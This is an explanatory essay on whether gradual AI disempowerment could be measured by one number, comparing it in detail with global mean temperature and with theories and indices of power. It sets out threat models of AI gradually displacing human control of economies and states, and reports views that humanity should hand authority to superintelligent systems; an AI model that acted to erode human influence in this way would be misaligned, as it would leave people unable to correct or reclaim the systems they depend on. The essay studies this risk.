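# Can AI disempowerment be tracked by a single number, as global warming is by global mean temperature?

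## The question and its terms

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the systems people depend on, above all economies, states and cultures, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work and decisions that gave people that influence. It differs from the more familiar AI takeover scenario, in which AI systems seize power abruptly. Because gradual disempowerment may not happen at any single moment, some researchers would like a number that measures how far it has gone, as global mean temperature does for global warming.

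### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The thesis comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), six researchers who released it in January 2025 and published it that July as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In their view, large institutions have served ordinary people as well as they have for two reasons. The first is explicit control, since voters can remove a government and customers can take their money elsewhere. The second is that institutions could not run without people. A firm needs workers and has to offer them enough to turn up. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and employed, and it also needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

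AI may remove firms' and governments' need for people's work. If AI systems do the work, a firm can profit with few employees, and a government can tax the firm instead of wages. Citizens can still vote, but the government has much less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already fail to do what people want in many ways, and that AI could make this worse by pursuing the institutions' existing goals more effectively.

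Losses in one area also cause losses in others. People who lose economic standing usually look to politics for a remedy, but economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people tell about their culture, so losing economic standing also weakens that remedy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could become effectively irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and of any realistic way to restore it. They note that people might stay alive and prosperous throughout.

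David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that the danger would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. Competition between firms and between states could still push people aside. Duvenaud's personal estimate, which is not based on a measured trend, was a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

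Whether handing tasks to AI disempowers people depends largely on whether they can take those tasks back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, has given up a decision without losing power in a worrying sense. The thesis requires that people lose these means of taking back control, and evidence that AI does more work each year does not show that this is happening.

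### An outcome without a date

Gradual disempowerment is hard to detect because, unlike a coup, it does not happen on a particular day. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control would decrease subtly, and that people might not notice until they had already ceded authority. For example, a benefits office might let software sort its applications, then let it recommend decisions, then let it issue the routine ones, and finally stop training staff to decide cases. Each change may save money and reduce errors, and a reviewer who considered any one of them could reasonably approve it.

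In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe the same danger, that no single change looks catastrophic. They also point to theories on which late detection would help little, because past a certain threshold the skills, institutions and political standing that people would need to reclaim their role may no longer exist.

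Forecasting runs into a related difficulty, because a forecasting question needs an outcome that outsiders can check by a stated date. One attempt to define such an outcome for disempowerment is *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* on Metaculus, a website where forecasters post probabilities and are later scored for accuracy. The combined estimate from 16 forecasters was 7.9%, within a range of 3% to 23%. A thinly traded market on the same question at Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, stood at 34%. The question came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which was looking for the questions that AI experts found most informative about catastrophic risk.

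With so few participants, neither estimate is strong evidence. The wording is also a problem because it refers to an event. Humans could lose authority gradually over many years without anything happening that a judge would recognise as an event, and the question would then resolve "no" even though the loss it was meant to capture was continuing.

Bets have the same weakness. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) separates out questions that look like forecasting questions but may be impossible to resolve, and suggests a "resolution council", a panel that would settle them using its own judgment. A council could settle a wager between two people who trusted it, but it would still need a standard for how much influence people had lost. Without one, a different council might rule the other way.

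Forecasting published statistics avoids most of this. In Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data: The Next 100 Years*, forecasters predicted the path of 30 data series over the coming century. Their predictions can later be checked against figures from Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics. If a figure for disempowerment were published regularly, people could forecast its value in 2035 without deciding what counts as the moment of loss.

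### The missing measure

Kulveit and colleagues call for work to detect and quantify disempowerment, and they propose several specific metrics. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists estimating human disempowerment among their proposed remedies, along with preventing excessive AI influence and strengthening human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* summarises their research priorities as distinguishing AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, finding the tipping points beyond which influence is critically compromised, and testing how well different interventions work. The last two seem to require a measure, because a tipping point has to lie somewhere on a scale and an intervention's effect has to be judged against a reading taken before it.

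In April 2026 Moon and Boudreaux wrote that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose a formal model of how groups reach decisions and derive metrics from it. There is also little evidence from actual use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that little empirical work preceded it, and describes itself as the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI assistants.

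### Scalars, indexes and sets

One kind of measure is a *scalar indicator*, a single number, reported over time, that represents the state of a larger system. Body temperature is a familiar example. A parent who reads 39.5 °C on a child's thermometer knows that the child is ill, but not what the illness is.

A *composite index* is a single number made by rescaling several measures and combining them with weights. For example, the compiler of a university league table puts measures such as staff numbers, citations and survey answers on a common scale, weights them, and adds them up to get each university's score. A *set of indicators*, or dashboard, reports several measures side by side without combining them. A car's dashboard shows speed, fuel and engine temperature separately because an average of the three would be of no use to the driver.

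Proposals of this kind already exist for AI. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts forward a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted sum of four parts:

- the share of widely consumed cultural works that people primarily made;
- the share of decisions about distributing and curating culture that people take;
- how common and how deep people's cultural contact with one another is, compared with their contact with AI;
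- the diversity of AI-generated and AI-curated culture, relative to what people in that jurisdiction produced.

The weights add up to one, and each jurisdiction sets them according to its own priorities, so two countries with identical data could publish different scores. If a statistical office published the four parts separately, the index would become a set of indicators, and readers would have to decide how to weight them.

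*Global mean temperature*, the example that advocates of a single number have in mind, is the area-weighted average of surface temperature changes relative to a reference period. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep the rise well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. They thus use the same measure to describe the state of the climate and to set the goal of policy.

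### Three separate questions

Whether AI disempowerment could have a counterpart to global mean temperature is really three questions, and people often run them together:

1. Does an underlying quantity exist, some amount of human influence that can rise and fall?
2. If it exists, can anyone measure it?
3. Would it be useful to publish one number even if the answer to both of those is no?

A quantity can exist even if nobody can measure it, like the number of fish in the Atlantic at a given moment. It is less clear that disempowerment is a single quantity at all, because the word covers several conditions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2024 analysis by Bales that describes three: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to obtain desirable things; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key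 role in determining humanity's future. A population could be rich and well cared for, and therefore far from incapacitated, yet have no say in where its society was heading. If these conditions vary independently, there may be no single amount of disempowerment to measure.

Even if the quantity exists, measuring it would require fixed definitions and common units. Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), but caution that neither term has an agreed scalar measure. Until both terms have one, the formula only expresses a worry that capability may be growing faster than control.

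*Who's in Charge?* concentrates on situational disempowerment, which concerns individuals, because it is tractable to study. This includes, for example, the degree to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate. In data from user feedback, the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, for reasons the study could not determine. This finding concerns people in conversation with AI assistants and provides little evidence about whether governments and firms still need those people, which is central to the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues.

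A number can be useful even if it does not measure a real quantity. Few people believe that a league table measures a real quantity called university quality, yet applicants consult it and universities change what they do in response, sometimes for the worse. A disempowerment number might also draw attention or force a debate. But someone who defends it only on those grounds cannot also claim that a rise from 40 to 50 means that people have lost a certain amount of power.

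### The argument over control in late 2026

These questions spread beyond the research literature in the autumn of 2026. On 19 October CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience. Later that week Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus". He uses the term for the assumption that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), in his own name rather than OpenAI's.

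Ball argued that believers in this consensus had overestimated the speed of change. If they had known five or ten years ago what AI can do today, he said, they would have predicted much higher joblessness, and disempowerment "much further along than it actually appears to be" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Anyone can check the claim about joblessness against government unemployment rates, but there is no published measure for checking the claim about disempowerment, which may be just as true.

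In November the dispute became one between companies. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounted a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to eventual rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. On 25 November Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing safety-critical decisions to AI. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said the reporting had blurred the difference between AI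 governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car.

Any measure would have to take a position on that difference. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). That is close to complete delegation of coding tasks, but it may involve very little delegation of governance, provided that people still decide what to build and can reject the result. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that delegating enough tasks can change who governs without anyone choosing it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science, which a measure of either kind of delegation would miss.

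Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that AI should maximise human empowerment. Neither company cited a figure that outsiders could use to tell whether people had more control over its systems than a year before.

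## Why a single temperature works for climate

Global warming can be summarized by one figure, the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature. In 2025 that temperature was 1.39 °C above its 1850–1900 average, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that follows the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate. The figure is calculated from a very large number of local measurements, and some critics have argued that such an average has no physical meaning. It is still useful because of how the climate behaves, so a single number for AI disempowerment would need a separate justification.

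### From thermometers to one number

Global mean temperature is calculated from ordinary temperature readings. NASA's *This is How Scientists Measure Global Temperature* explains that tens of thousands of weather stations record air temperature over land, while ships and buoys record temperature at the sea surface. For each station, NASA's scientists calculate how far the temperature has moved from that station's own average over a baseline period, 1951–1980 in their case. They then average these differences, which climatologists call anomalies, rather than the readings themselves.

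Scientists use anomalies, which are differences from a place's normal temperature, because neighbouring places can have very different temperatures and still change by similar amounts. A mountaintop is colder than the valley below it, so if the valley's station closed, a plain average of the two would drop even though the weather had stayed the same. Anomalies are more alike. When Denver is 2 degrees warmer than normal, for example, so is the top of Bear Peak, 40 miles away. NASA finds that anomalies correlate strongly at distances of up to 800 miles, because weather systems can be that large. This lets scientists estimate anomalies in places with few thermometers, such as the Sahara and Antarctica, from the nearest stations.

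The next step is to make each part of the Earth count according to its size. NOAA's *Background Information*, from the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, describes a grid of boxes that each span 5 degrees of latitude and 5 degrees of longitude. The boxes get narrower towards the poles. One at 60° north covers about half the area of one at the equator, so it gets about half the weight. In symbols, the global figure is

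ΔT = Σ wᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄ᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the current temperature in box i, T̄ᵢ is the average for the same box over the baseline period, and wᵢ is the box's share of the Earth's surface. The shares add up to one.

Global mean warming can be calculated by averaging the warming over land and ocean, weighted by area. Forster and colleagues report that in 2016–2025 land was 1.81 °C warmer than in 1850–1900 and the ocean was 1.03 °C warmer. Land makes up about 29% of the surface, so the global figure is 0.29 × 1.81 + 0.71 × 1.03, or 1.26 °C, which matches the figure they publish for the decade.

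This calculation weights each place by its area, which anyone can check. A compiler of the Cultural Human Influence Index would instead have to decide how much music matters compared with friendship. Using area is still a choice. Weighting by population would probably give a higher average, since people live on land, which has warmed more than the ocean. Does physics give any reason to prefer one average to another?

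### The objection that no global temperature exists

*Does a Global Temperature Exist?* (Essex, McKitrick and Andresen, 2006) argues that a global average temperature has no physical meaning. It starts from a textbook distinction between two kinds of quantity. *Extensive* quantities, such as mass, volume and energy, grow with the size of a system and can be added, so two one-kilogram bags of flour contain two kilograms of flour. *Intensive* quantities, such as temperature and pressure, do not depend on size and cannot be meaningfully added, so two cups of tea at 60 °C do not make a pot of tea at 120 °C.

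An airline can use the average mass of its passengers because multiplying it by the number of passengers gives a total mass that the aircraft has to lift. Adding up temperatures gives no such physical total. Essex and colleagues concluded that the average temperature is not the temperature of anything. A glacier melts according to the temperature at the glacier, but the average also depends on the temperature in a distant desert, which has no effect on the ice.

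Their second argument is that there are infinitely many averages to choose from. One large family, the power means, has the form

Mᵣ = [(T₁ʳ + T₂ʳ + … + T_Nʳ) / N]^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. With r = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. As r approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of all N values. The case r = 4 arises in radiation physics because an ideal radiator emits heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

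Physics sometimes determines which of these averages applies, but it isn't always the same one. Essex and colleagues consider two bodies with equal heat capacity that come to a common temperature. The bodies end up at the arithmetic mean of their starting temperatures if heat simply flows from one to the other, and at the geometric mean if an ideal engine extracts work from the temperature difference.

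To show that averages can contradict one another, Essex and colleagues imagined a glass of ice water at 2 °C and a cup of coffee at 33 °C, both left in a room at 20 °C. The arithmetic mean of the two rises from 17.5 °C to 20 °C, while the root mean square (r = 2) falls from about 23.4 °C to 20 °C, so the pair warms by one average and cools by the other. This particular contradiction comes from the Celsius scale, which sets zero at the freezing point of water. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, all four averages they tried rise. A climate scientist who signs himself Rasmus (2007) made a similar complaint about units in a reply on the blog RealClimate, also called *Does a Global Temperature Exist?*

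Different averages can still move in opposite directions after the change of scale. Suppose one place cools from 250 K to 239 K and another warms from 300 K to 311.5 K. The arithmetic mean rises from 275 K to 275.25 K, while the geometric mean falls from 273.86 K to 272.85 K. The table gives the changes in four averages for this case and for one in which both places warm by 1 K.

| Average | Places move to 239 K and 311.5 K | Both places warm by 1 K |
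|---|---|---|
| Harmonic (r = −1) | −2.25 K | +1.01 K |
| Geometric (r → 0) | −1.01 K | +1.00 K |
| Arithmetic (r = 1) | +0.25 K | +1.00 K |
| Fourth-power (r = 4) | +3.81 K | +0.99 K |

When one place warms and the other cools, whether the average rises or falls depends on whether it gives more weight to the colder place or the warmer one. When both warm together, every power mean rises, whatever the value of r, because raising any one of the numbers raises the mean. The different means also rise by nearly the same amount.

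Essex and colleagues agree that every reasonable average rises if the temperature rises at every location, but they say that this does not happen on the real Earth. Their objection therefore depends on an empirical claim about how much of the Earth is warming at the same time.

Their evidence for it is weak. They took temperature records from 12 weather stations, from Phoenix in Arizona to Halley in Antarctica, for 1979 to 2000, and calculated the trend in many averages. The arithmetic mean rose by 0.06 °C per decade, and most of the others fell. But with so few stations, local weather can easily hide a small trend. Many of the averages were also extreme, with exponents as large as 125 and as small as −125. With an exponent of 100, a station at 300 K contributes about 30 times as much to the sum as one at 290 K, so the average mostly follows the hottest stations. Some milder averages also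 gave conflicting trends, as one would expect if some of the 12 places had warmed and others had cooled.

The *Global Temperature Report for 2025*, from the independent research group Berkeley Earth, covers the whole surface and includes two more decades of warming. It found that 97% of the Earth's surface was significantly warmer in 2025 than its 1951–1980 average, and the other 3% was at about the same temperature. A critic could still construct an average that fell, but only by designing it to fall, for example by giving enormous weight to one patch of ocean.

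### A common signal

The main point of the RealClimate reply explains why the Earth looks like the second column of the table rather than the first. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) affects surface temperatures everywhere, Rasmus wrote, whereas much of the natural variation raises the temperature in one place and lowers it in another. An ordinary average strengthens what the places have in common and cancels much of the rest. One can write the change at place i as

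ΔTᵢ = aᵢS + εᵢ

where S is the common signal, aᵢ is how strongly the place responds to it, and εᵢ is local variation. If the local variations at N places are independent and of similar size, the variation in their average is smaller by a factor of √N.

A rough calculation shows how much averaging helps. A circle with a radius of 800 miles, the distance over which anomalies correlate strongly, covers about 1% of the Earth's surface, so the Earth has roughly 100 regions whose weather is mostly independent. If the annual temperature in each typically varied by 1 °C, their average would vary by about 0.1 °C. The real figure is close. In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014), Stefan Rahmstorf, another RealClimate author, put the standard deviation of annual global temperature around its long-term path at less than 0.1 °C.

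In this reply, Rasmus suggested that the choice of average may not need a physical justification, since its purpose is to test whether a signal is present. He did not try to show that the mean is the temperature of some object, which is the idea that Essex and colleagues attacked. He added that global sea level would also serve, and that it has a direct physical meaning because it represents the volume of water in the oceans. The indicator has to respond to what people are investigating. If rising CO₂ had warmed half the planet and cooled the other half, the objection would have been a good one, and the argument about signals would not have answered it.

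Scientists can also check how much of the average comes from the common cause. Forster and colleagues used three statistical methods to separate human-caused warming from the effects of the Sun, volcanoes and natural variability. For 2016–2025, they attribute 1.24 °C of the observed 1.26 °C of warming to human activity. Single years are noisier. Observed temperature was 0.15 °C above the human-caused level in 2024 and 0.06 °C below it in 2022, so comparing only those two years would greatly exaggerate the speed of warming.

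### What the average connects to

Global mean temperature is useful because it has well-understood connections to the pollution that causes warming, the emissions governments can limit, and the conditions people experience where they live. Without such connections, a number can be of little use even if it carries a clear signal.

The connection to pollution runs through *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance that a cause such as CO₂ produces. The unit is watts per square metre. If F is the forcing and N is the surplus energy that the planet is currently absorbing, then approximately

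N = F − λΔT

A warmer surface sends more heat into space, and λ is the extra heat it sends for each degree of warming. The surface warms until this extra heat balances the forcing.

Forster and colleagues estimate that the total forcing from human activity in 2025 was 3.10 watts per square metre relative to 1750 (range 2.35 to 3.83). CO₂ contributes 2.37, methane 0.57, nitrous oxide 0.23 and a group of industrial gases 0.41. Aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust that reflect sunlight, subtract about 0.96, and several smaller terms make up the rest. Since these are all in the same unit, scientists can add up the effects of a cow, a coal plant and a leaking refrigerator without choosing weights.

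The planet's energy surplus averaged 1.12 watts per square metre over 2013–2025. Subtracting this from the forcing leaves about 2 watts per square metre, which is the extra heat the Earth now radiates because people have warmed it by 1.37 °C. That implies a λ of roughly 1.4 watts per square metre for each degree, although the figures cover slightly different periods. The surplus also means that temperature lags behind the forcing, so the surface would keep warming for a long time even if the forcing stayed constant.

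The connection to emissions is simpler than most people would expect. The warming that CO₂ causes is close to proportional to all the CO₂ that people have ever emitted:

ΔT from CO₂ ≈ TCRE × cumulative emissions

The central estimate of the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) is 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂. A tonne has about the same effect no matter who emits it or when. The world now emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, which adds roughly 0.02 °C.

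A government can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate how much CO₂ the world can still emit before reaching a given temperature. For a limit of 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues subtract the 1.24 °C of human-caused warming in 2016–2025 and another 0.10 °C for future warming from other pollutants. They divide the remaining 0.16 °C by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, which gives about 360 billion tonnes. That amount is counted from the middle of the decade, so they subtract the 213 billion tonnes emitted since then, and another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. After rounding, the budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying within the limit, or a little more than three years of emissions at the current rate.

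The budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller than this arithmetic suggests, depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants. That is more than the entire budget left for 1.5 °C, though the same uncertainty would matter less for a higher limit. The formula is still valuable because governments can see from it that CO₂ emissions have to fall to about zero for warming to stop.

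The last connection is to local conditions. Over a few decades, the change in a place's temperature is roughly a fixed multiple of the global change:

ΔT at place i ≈ aᵢ × ΔT

Land has warmed about 1.4 times as much as the global average, and the ocean about 0.8 times as much. The hottest day of the year, averaged over all land outside Antarctica, was 1.92 °C hotter in 2016–2025 than before industrialisation, about 1.5 times the global change. A farmer can therefore learn something from the global number about how much hotter the hottest days will be in a world that is 2 °C warmer, but cannot use it to predict next summer's weather.

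Other kinds of harm follow the average less closely. The typical patch of ocean had 58 days of marine heatwave a year in 2016–2025, compared with 36 in 2007–2016, a much larger proportional increase than in temperature. Rainfall is even harder to link to the average. Gabi Hegerl, a climate scientist at the University of Edinburgh, said in Pidcock (2014), *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming*, that temperature drives changes in rainfall to a large extent. But Forster and colleagues find little agreement between records of rainfall over land, and they cite research showing that only 13.4% of the land has monitoring that meets international standards. The link between global temperature and local heat is therefore much better established than the link with local drought or flood.

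### The dispute of 2014

Governments adopted a 2 °C limit on warming at the UN climate summit in Cancún in 2010. In October 2014, a year before the Paris summit, David Victor, a professor of international relations, and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, published a commentary in *Nature* urging governments to drop it. They argued that no single index could capture the risks of climate change, according to Dickinson College's *Ditch the 2°C limit?*, and proposed a set of planetary "vital signs" instead. They compared this to doctors checking blood pressure, heart rate and body mass.

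*‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’*, a summary from their university, UC San Diego, sets out their criticism of temperature. They said that surface temperature had hardly risen since 1998, although the climate was under growing stress. About 93% of the excess heat was going into the oceans, where a measure of air temperature would not immediately register it, and the Arctic was warming quickly. Governments also have no direct control over temperature. Kennel said that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to".

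Rahmstorf replied that policy needs one long-term goal for judging everyone's efforts, and that temperature was the obvious candidate because it is closely linked to both forcing and most impacts. He thought the apparent pause came from starting in 1998, an exceptionally hot year. He also objected to the alternatives. An index of extreme events, which are rare by definition, would fluctuate far more than the global average. Heat in the deep ocean will stay there for at least a thousand years, so it is unclear how it relates to risks to people on land.

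A limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases would be closer to what governments control, but Rahmstorf argued against it because it would be further from the harm. Scientists at the time estimated that doubling CO₂ would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so governments might have to renegotiate a concentration limit each time the estimate improved. With a temperature limit, they could keep the goal and adjust the path towards it. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer observed that either limit involves uncertainty, because temperature is only probabilistically related to emissions and concentration is only probabilistically related to impacts.

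Victor accepted that description in his reply, in The New York Times' *getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), but drew a different conclusion. He argued that climatologists like temperature because it is close to what they study, but a goal is supposed to change how people behave. He concluded from experience with the UN's Millennium Development Goals that indicators should respond to human action within a few years. He added that central bankers do not set interest rates by looking at one number. He was willing to include global temperature among the indicators, as long as it was not the only one.

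*UN climate change talks*, by Hare, Schleußner and Schaeffer of the German research organisation Climate Analytics, called temperature a very good composite indicator of many serious risks. It also pointed out that adding goals, such as limits on sea-level rise or ocean acidification, would require governments to cut emissions further. This is an effective defence of the 2 °C limit, because it shows that having several goals would not make governments' task easier. But it also implies that a government could keep to the temperature limit and still allow other kinds of damage that it would want to prevent.

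Ocean acidification is the clearest case of a change that global mean temperature does not capture. Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs CO₂ from the air, a direct chemical effect that does not depend on warming. If two worlds were equally warm but one had more CO₂ and less methane, that one would have the more acidic ocean. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight but would leave the CO₂ in the water. Rahmstorf named acidification as a notable exception to his own case. The German government's scientific advisers, who first proposed the 2 °C limit, had also proposed separate limits for ocean acidity and sea level.

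Changes in aerosol pollution can also make the temperature misleading. Forster and colleagues estimate that the main greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6 °C of warming by 2025, and that cooling from other pollution, mostly aerosols, offset part of it. As countries clean up their air, some of that cooling disappears and the temperature rises faster. Someone who watched only the temperature might wrongly infer that greenhouse gas emissions had jumped.

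Each side was right about a different use of the number. Temperature has worked as a long-term measure, as Rahmstorf said it would. The pause was short, and the decade 2016–2025 was 0.32 °C warmer than the one before it. Victor and Kennel had a point about following the climate from year to year. Forster and colleagues consider the total heat in the oceans, land, ice and air a more robust guide over periods of up to a decade, because currents can move heat between the surface and the deep ocean. Temperature is one of the 12 sets of indicators they publish. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, had drawn the same distinction in 2014. He told Pidcock that a series of vital signs was fine for monitoring, but that using all of them to set policy would be too complicated.

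### Five tests for an AI number

Global mean temperature works because of particular facts about the climate, even though it is not the temperature of any object and misses some important harms. Similar facts may or may not hold for AI and human influence. Climatologists also started with an instrument that measures something real. Even Essex and colleagues accepted this about a thermometer in Phoenix, and objected only to averaging its reading with one from Greenland. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for how much influence the residents of Phoenix have over their city. If researchers had one, or something close enough, they could apply five tests to the resulting number.

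The first is a *common cause*. Greenhouse gases warm almost the whole surface of the Earth. AI would resemble this if its spread reduced people's influence in most countries and most areas of life at once. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar, arguing that losses of influence in the economy lead to losses in politics and culture. But AI may also increase some people's influence. A worker who loses her job to one AI system might use another to win a dispute with her landlord or challenge a tax bill. If such gains and losses are both common, the situation resembles that of the two places that moved to 239 K and 311.5 K.

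*Robustness to the averaging rule* is closely related, and a compiler could check it by calculating the number in several reasonable ways. Suppose human influence fell by 3% when countries were weighted by population but rose by 2% when they were weighted by the size of their economies. The disagreement would be worth knowing about, but publishing either figure as the state of the world would be misleading. If every reasonable rule showed a fall, the choice of rule would matter much less, as it matters little for temperature.

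A single number also has to be *linked to harm*. A warmer world has hotter days where people live, and scientists can estimate how much hotter. A rise in an AI number would have to go with losses people have reason to care about, such as being unable to reverse a decision or replace a system that serves them badly. If the number rose in the same way when a hospital bought better scheduling software, it would measure AI use, not disempowerment. The link need not be perfect, since temperature misses ocean acidification, but the people who compile the number should know what it leaves out and measure that separately.

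Cumulative emissions provide a *link to something policy can change*. A finance minister cannot set the temperature, but she can tax coal, and she can use the near-linear relation between cumulative emissions and warming to estimate how much warming a billion tonnes of CO2 causes. An AI number would need a similar link to some quantity that governments or companies control and whose effect on the number they can estimate in advance. Victor's complaint applies here as well. If the effect takes 20 years to show up, several elections will pass before a government that acts sees any result or looks better than one that does nothing.

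The last test is *independent measurement*. Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* used eight separate datasets, from groups in the United States, Europe, Japan and China, to rank 2025 among the hottest years. NASA reports that the main groups use different methods and get closely matching results, which also fit data from satellites, tree rings and ice cores. An error or a political decision at one agency would therefore be easy to notice. Much of the information about AI, however, comes from the companies that sell it. For example, outsiders have no second set of records for checking Anthropic's figure for how much of its code Claude writes. Even in climate science, independent measurement costs money and can disappear. Forster and colleagues warn that public funding decisions and the retirement of satellites threaten the measurements of the Earth's energy balance on which their indicators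 depend.

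## Whether human power is a measurable quantity

Temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it. When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, and this determines which is hotter. Human power is this kind of quantity only if some fact determines which of two people, or two societies, has more of it. Political theorists disagree about what that fact would be. Researchers in voting theory and computer science have proposed exact definitions, but each requires information that nobody has about a whole society.

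### Rival ideas of power

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the extent to which one party, A, can get another, B, to do something that B would not otherwise do. One could measure this in a single case by comparing what B does with and without A's intervention. A manager who gets a clerk to come in on Saturday has power over one day of the clerk's time. We cannot tell from Dahl's definition whether that is more or less power than a bank has when it gets ten customers to sign a form, and an overall figure would depend on thousands of such comparisons.

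Later critics described two more "faces" of power. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people also exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what others want. Both are harder to observe than Dahl's kind. A council that votes down a housing scheme leaves a record, but if officials never mention the scheme, there is no vote to record. Residents who have come to see the housing shortage as natural will not complain about it.

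*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2025) reviews these disputes and cites Mark Haugaard's view that power is a "family resemblance" concept, with no single best definition. The word "game" is similar, since chess, football and solitaire resemble one another in various ways, but it is hard to name a feature that all games share. Haugaard's family includes episodic power, which someone exercises on a particular occasion; dispositional power, a capacity that someone has whether or not they use it; and systemic power, the way a social system gives people unequal capacities. Gradual disempowerment is mainly a loss of capacities, such as voters' ability to remove a government, which gives them influence over it even in years when they choose not to use it.

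The political scientist David Baldwin considers it a common mistake to measure power as a single number or to equate it with resources such as money. Kim and colleagues cite his warning but still propose a composite index covering the bases, means, scope and degree of power. They point out that indices such as the Human Development Index have changed what policymakers pay attention to, which is a reason to publish a number even if power is not one quantity. Their index would mainly measure the power that groups such as technology companies exercise over others, so it would provide only indirect evidence about what ordinary people can still do.

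Even if "power" covers several related concepts, we can pick one and define it exactly. Mathematicians have been doing this for voting power since the 1940s.

### Voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can change the result of a vote. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf, who later arrived at it independently. To calculate it, one lists every winning coalition, which is any group with enough yes votes to pass a motion. A member of the group is critical if the motion would fail without their vote. A voter's Banzhaf power is the number of times that voter is critical, divided by the total for all voters.

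In a committee of five that decides by majority, each member is critical when exactly two of the other four vote yes, which happens in six combinations. The five members therefore have 30 critical votes in total, and each has 20% of the power. If an AI system takes one of the seats, it also has 20%.

Now suppose that AI systems hold two seats and always vote together, as one voter with two votes. The pair is critical when one or two of the three people vote yes, which again happens in six combinations. Each person is critical in only two combinations, one where the pair votes yes and the other two people vote no, and one where the pair votes no and the other two people vote yes. The AI pair therefore has 6 of the 12 critical votes, or 50% of the power, with 40% of the seats. If AI systems held three seats and voted together, they would win every vote and have 100% of the power.

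These figures depend on the AI seats voting together. Three systems that voted independently would have 20% each, like any other member. Anyone compiling such a number would need to know how often different AI systems reach the same decision, which cannot be learned from the committee's rules.

The index requires a list of voters, the number of votes each one has, and the threshold for passing a motion, and it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Most human influence doesn't work this way. No committee sets the general level of rents or decides which songs become popular. Even where people do vote, the index can stay the same while their influence disappears. In an election with a million voters who each vote at random, one voter has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being decisive. That chance would stay the same if the government stopped depending on taxes from its citizens'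 wages, as long as they kept the vote.

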